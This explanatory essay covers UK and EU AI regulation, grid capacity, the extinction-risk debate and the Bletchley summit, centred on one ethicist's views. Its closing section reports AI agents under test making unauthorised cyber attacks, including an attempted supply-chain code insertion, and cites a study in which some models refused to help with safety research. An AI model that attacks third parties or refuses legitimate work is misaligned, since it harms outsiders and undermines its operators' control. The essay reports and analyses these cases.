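The UK government's white paper of March 2023 set out what it called a pro-innovation approach. Each existing regulator would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, in its own field, and Parliament would pass no general AI law. A month later, Hare similarly said that American regulators could already pursue AI companies for false advertising or anti-competitive behaviour, and that the music industry was using copyright law to get AI-generated songs taken down.

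Supporters of light regulation argue that a detailed statute writes today's guesses about AI into law, and that the technology will have changed before the law takes effect. They say existing regulators can judge AI in their own fields better than a new authority could, because a medicines regulator already understands clinical risk and a financial regulator understands lending. They also argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, which protects large ones from competition. Angel Alberich-Bayarri, who runs a medical imaging company, told Ward, in *Radiology responds to launch of U.K. AI action plan*, that AI in the health service could mean quicker diagnosis of cancer and rare diseases. On this view, a rule that delays such a tool by a year harms the patients it would have helped that year, even though nobody can name them.

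There is some evidence that regulation can hinder innovation. Hare says nobody calls safety rules for aircraft and medicines a hindrance to innovation, but economists have said so about medicines for half a century. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those drugs may have been useless, and some of the apps may have relied on data they should never have had, so the losses may be smaller than the counts suggest. They are still evidence against Hare's claim that regulation like the GDPR fosters innovation.

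The British approach depends on weak regulators. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools, and that regulators in general lack the money and powers to deal with AI. PoliticsHome reported that in February 2024 the government set aside £10 million to build up regulators' expertise and conceded that binding measures would eventually be necessary. The approach has few rules, as Hare requires, but it does badly on her requirement for enforcement, because a regulator can act on a principle only where another law already gives it the power.

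Labour came to office in July 2024 promising to legislate for the most powerful models. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford and published in January 2025, emphasised innovation instead. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* reported that Clifford recommended a more centralised system if the existing regulators did too little to promote innovation. The government endorsed this and his 49 other recommendations.

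By February 2026 ministers had published neither a draft AI bill nor a consultation on one, according to Lord Chris Holmes' *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). Holmes, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for a general AI law, noted that the government had suggested it might legislate separately on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and an "AI growth lab", and called this piecemeal. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the new parliamentary session, contained no general AI bill.

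### The EU AI Act

In April 2023 Hare told Tarran that the EU's planned AI Act did not really cover systems like ChatGPT, and that she was not sure good regulation should cover the technology itself rather than its uses. The negotiators decided to regulate both. Under the final law of 2024, makers of generative models must share some information about how they train them, and stricter rules apply to more powerful models and to AI in sensitive fields such as policing and critical infrastructure. The maximum fine is 7 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, according to GZERO Media's *How to govern the unknown*.

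The part of the Act closest to the fork test is a list of forbidden practices, in force since February 2025. The list started with eight, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour and copying faces from the internet to build a recognition database, as Clearview AI did. Eight bans are few enough to remember, but they are less clear than a ban on stabbing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed well over a hundred pages of guidance to explain them.

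Other parts of the Act are closer to Hare's comparison with aircraft regulation. Since August 2025 companies have had to document their general-purpose models, and the makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that breach these rules. For "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, the Act borrows from the EU's product safety law, which covers products such as lifts and toys. The supplier must show that the system meets the required standard before putting it on the market.

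The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under it, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay means job applicants in the EU wait longer for protection from faulty screening systems. But enforcing the original date would have meant punishing companies for not meeting unfinished standards, which fails Hare's requirement of clarity.

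Critics of the omnibus call it deregulation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues that simplifying the rules should mean making them more precise, with clear responsibilities and consistent procedures. Hare would presumably agree. She told the Association of Nordic Engineers that companies resist every regulation but do better once they know where the boundaries are. Postponing a rule does not make it clearer, so the value of the delay depends on whether the standards are ready by the new dates.

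### The Action Plan and the electricity grid

Hare questions whether the UK can build what its Action Plan promises. The plan aims to increase publicly controlled computing power at least twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI growth zones", where data centres get faster planning approval. Ward reports that technology companies had committed £14 billion, and that the plan forecasts AI will add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

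When the plan came out, Hare told BBC News that weak growth and rising borrowing costs made it hard to see who would pay, and that the grid was not "fit for purpose". She added that the UK had no supercomputer among the world's top 50. That changed within six months, when Isambard-AI in Bristol entered the rankings at number 11.

In October 2025 Hare told SuperDataScience that the UK needs data centres, but asked where they would go, whether gas, nuclear or renewable power would run them, and whether there would be blackouts. She said the country had the highest electricity prices in Europe. This is broadly right for industrial users, including data centres, though German households pay more than British ones.

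The figures mostly support Hare on the grid. Data centres use roughly 2.5 per cent of the UK's electricity, and Long's *Energy moonshot needed for UK to become AI superpower* cites a forecast that their demand will quadruple by 2030. According to Ofgem, the energy regulator, projects waiting to draw power from the grid totalled 125 gigawatts in June 2025, up from 41 gigawatts the previous November. Britain's peak demand is only about 45 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the speculative ones delay the serious ones in the queue.

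The shortage is largely one of transmission capacity. Climate Action's *AI emerges as key tool for managing Britain's clean power transition* cites a Tony Blair Institute study reporting that the UK wasted about 8.3 terawatt-hours of wind power in 2024 because the grid could not use it. That averages nearly 950 megawatts over the year, enough for an enormous data centre, but much of the wasted wind is in Scotland and most British data centres are around London. Balancing the system cost £2.7 billion in 2024–25, and this could rise to £8 billion a year by 2030 if the bottlenecks remain.

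The government accepts that there is a problem. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the technology secretary promised growth zones better access to power and announced an AI Energy Council to bring the AI and energy industries together. *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a November 2025 paper from the technology department (DSIT), devotes its first chapters after the introduction to speeding up grid connections and cutting energy prices. Putting data centres near Scottish wind farms would help with both.

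Hare is therefore right about the current grid, but whether it can support the plan by 2030 depends on how much the country builds before then. The engineer John Lazar sees good progress on clean generation and transmission, but warns in *Upgrading the grid risks ending up like HS2* that the upgrade could run years late and far over budget, as the high-speed railway did. Hare also worries about Britain's record on large projects, and suggests checking in five to ten years how many of the promised data centres exist.

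When Krohn asked Hare which frontier technology was the most urgent for the next decade, with AI, cybersecurity and the metaverse among the choices, she instead named the climate crisis and biodiversity loss. She said AI could help with these but that she did not think it was doing so yet. The Tony Blair Institute, which favours rapid adoption of AI, suggests using it to predict windy spells and shift flexible electricity use into them, so that less wind power is wasted.

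Hare said she chose climate because it affects everything else, it gets too little attention, and other countries have already found solutions that work, so "we just have to do it". These are good reasons for a researcher deciding where to spend the next ten years. They do not show that climate change is more dangerous than AI, because she did not estimate how much damage either might do.

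## Extinction warnings, the Bletchley summit and AI Decoded

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the field's best-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

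In BBC News' *AI could lead to extinction, experts warn*, Hare said the signatories were still building the technology and raising billions of dollars for it, and "that's not really a mitigation strategy, is it?" She pointed to other serious thinkers who had not signed. They were warning about discrimination, misinformation and election interference, which she said were already happening, and not about "science fiction risks". If nobody discusses those harms, she argued, the companies can keep making money while everyone else thinks about things that may never happen. She said she wanted people to think about both kinds of risk.

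Within minutes, the presenter left out that last claim when summarizing Hare's view for a panel guest. The presenter said that, in Hare's view, the people giving the warning were the ones making money from AI, then added that if they were so worried they should just stop. Hare had not asked anybody to stop, and she had also called the signatories serious people and said she listened to them.

### Building what they warn about

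Hare's first claim is true of the company heads but not of everyone on the list. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. At a Chatham House event in October 2023, Bengio said nobody knew how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as intended. He wanted governments to register and license the largest models, and to be able to withdraw a licence if a system proved unsafe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also asked the US Senate for a licensing agency two weeks before the statement. Some signatories were therefore proposing ways to reduce the risk.

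Anthropic answers the charge that developers should not build what they fear by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming whoever builds it, so it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier. It says such companies can study the newest models and influence rivals and regulators. A company that stopped alone, in its view, would lose that influence and barely slow the others down.

Every company can think of itself as the careful one. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop the technology alone, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each new company has made the race harder to stop, which has made joining it seem more justified.

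If a company keeps building only because its rivals would, it should welcome rules that bind all of them. OpenAI's record is mixed. In June 2023, three weeks after the statement, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In July it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to work on controlling superintelligent AI, but less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible. Building a dangerous technology does not prove that the builder's warnings are insincere, but Hare was right to ask what the companies were doing about the danger.

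### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The second claim is partly about motive and partly about effect. An executive's reasons for signing a statement are hard to establish, but researchers can measure how such warnings affect readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

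Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how large its impact would be, so in the second experiment they asked about the two separately. In the third they asked all three questions.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of present harms after extinction headlines |
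|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No clear change on any of the three questions |

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants still considered present harms more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

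One result in the table does fit Hare's claim. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. When researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (adjusted *P* = 0.051). It also didn't reappear in the larger June experiment, but that had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect among British readers.

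Five headlines are also little exposure compared with months of news coverage. A more serious limitation is that a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a government can fund or regulate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, concluding that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

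Hare's claim depends on an effect of this second kind, because companies can keep making money from a discriminatory product while the public worries about it, as long as no regulator acts. The better test is therefore what governments focused on, and the British government had a chance to show its priorities within six months.

### What the Bletchley summit covered and produced

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the University of Oxford (2023). They discussed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

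At the Chatham House event a week earlier, Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called this focus "a bit too narrow". She said that regulators probably could not yet oversee the algorithms already in everyday use, but that the government knew how to fix this and should get on with it. Jean Innes, head of the Alan Turing Institute, said of the two kinds of risk that "it's not either/or".

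The agenda was somewhat broader than the publicity suggested. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes the chairs' notes from four roundtables on risk. Delegates at the first three discussed the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, including election disruption, bias and global inequality, so the harms on Hare's list got about a quarter of the time for risks.

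Twenty-eight governments, including those of the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* reported. *After the Summit* (2023) quotes a passage in which they recognised the need to address fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, and noted the danger of manipulated content. They also said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) thought they were right to single out these developers, since most are companies with plenty of money.

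On the second day Sunak announced that eight companies would let governments test their models before release. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) noted how few details there were, and no law obliged the companies to take part.

Hare does not appear to have commented publicly on the summit. Her objection to voluntary principles, made in an interview late that year, would apply to the testing agreement. Other critics made points close to her second claim. The computer scientist Peta Masters worried in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, said in PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* that people had feared industry was framing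 the questions, but that ministers had listened to some extent. The final guest list had 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who now teaches at Oxford, defended the event, saying the alternative was "nothing at all".

The summit's most lasting product was the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When Sunak launched it, its remit covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

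This supports Hare's second claim better than the experiments do, because a public body with limited staff gave up work on a present harm to concentrate on graver dangers. But it is not conclusive. The institute's new priorities included fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, which are also present harms. Ministers were also courting a Trump administration that disliked work on AI bias, so they may have had a reason unrelated to extinction for dropping the subject.

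The EU has legislated on both risks, while the UK Parliament has passed no general law on either. This wider record does not show that attention to one risk has kept lawmakers from addressing the other.

### Thinking about both

Some critics of the extinction warnings wanted people to drop the subject. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 was headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to such critics, rests on the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Nobody would ignore a 5 per cent chance of a plane crashing. The survey figure is based only on guesses,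 but by this principle even a much lower chance would be too high to ignore.

In her third claim, Hare sides with the reply, although her phrase "science fiction risks" sounds more like the editorial. She does not offer a way to divide money or parliamentary time between catastrophic and everyday risks. The division matters less where one measure helps with both. Bennett thought the two were "very intertwined", because people who understand the models better can deal with both. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, went further and called short-term harms "a preview of the long-term risks", since in each case an AI does something its users did not want. That describes a chatbot that invents a criminal record quite well, but not a facial recognition van, which may do exactly what the police want and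 still be objectionable. For harms of that kind, a government would still have to decide how much money and time to give them.

### AI Decoded

Hare has been able to discuss both kinds of risk regularly on *AI Decoded*, which began as a weekly segment of the BBC News current affairs programme *The Context* and became a separate half-hour programme in April 2025. Hare makes filmed reports for it and questions guests in the studio.

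TheTVDB lists 25 editions of *AI Decoded* between April 2025 and February 2026. Five were about superintelligence, human-level AI or international action against its dangers. One of these, "Is AI an Existential Risk?" on 18 October 2025, featured Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Three weeks later Stephen Fry discussed advanced AI with Bengio. Most of the other editions were about things already happening, such as drone warfare, copyright and, in January 2026, the many deepfakes of the economist Yanis Varoufakis. In June 2026 an edition was about whether enthusiasm for AI was fading. This mixture is close to what Hare asked for in 2023, though the list of subjects is better evidence about the programme's editors than about her.

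The 7 June 2025 edition of BBC News' *AI Decoded* (2025) was about education. Hare reported from a trade fair in London, where she tried a talking avatar of Shakespeare made by the company 2wai. She asked it for a sonnet about sometimes loving AI and sometimes not believing the hype. In the studio she said she had been sceptical and would rather children went to books first, but if the avatar got them interested in Shakespeare, "why not?"

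Her main question was about money. Britain was closing libraries, she said, and many teachers were paying for school supplies themselves, so the product felt like "a ferrari when what kids need are basics". One of the company's guests replied that the product would be affordable and that governments should make it as cheap as possible, or free. Hare then said she was "all for it" if it could give any child a boost, rich or poor, without replacing teachers, parents or books.

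Hare applied her definition of technology ethics here, looking first for the benefit, then asking who would get it and what else the money could buy. When the presenter asked for her "burning question", she chose the cost. 2wai's chief technology officer had also told her that the system sends transcripts of what children ask it back to the school. He presented this as a help to teachers, who can see what a class has misunderstood before the exam, but it also means that every question a child asks the avatar at home is recorded. Hare did not raise this point, although the approach in her own book covers it. Her six branches of philosophy include one about power, and she had complained for years about surveillance that runs in only one direction.

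Another guest, the education adviser Mairead Pratschke, gave the edition's warning about misbehaving AI. She mentioned recent reports about Anthropic's chatbot Claude and explained that a "misaligned" model is one that behaves badly by human standards. Much more evidence of such behaviour emerged the following year.

### Where science fiction ends

The line Hare drew in 2023 was already less clear than it sounded. Discrimination by algorithms was well documented, but large-scale election interference using generative AI, which she counted as a present harm, was still mostly a forecast. In the British general election of July 2024, at least, the problem was milder than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute counted only 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation and found no sign that they had meaningfully affected the result.

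Meanwhile one of the "science fiction" risks came closer to happening. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Some of the AI agents had begun acting against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. AISI knew of no resulting harm to anyone. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack,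 which means tampering with software that other programs depend on.

None of this amounts to an extinction risk, and the test conditions were unusually loose. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two of the models frequently refused to help with some of the research.

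But an AI system has now pursued a task by attacking strangers, against its operators' wishes, so this no longer belongs among the risks that "may or may not happen in the future". It also does not fit Hare's other category, "hurting people right now", because nobody was hurt. The failure matters mainly because of what a more capable model might do, and people who sort risks into distant and current ones can easily overlook it. The body that Sunak set up at Bletchley to look at frontier AI found and disclosed the failure, which is a point in favour of the summit's narrow focus, but it had also run the test that exposed real people to the attacks.
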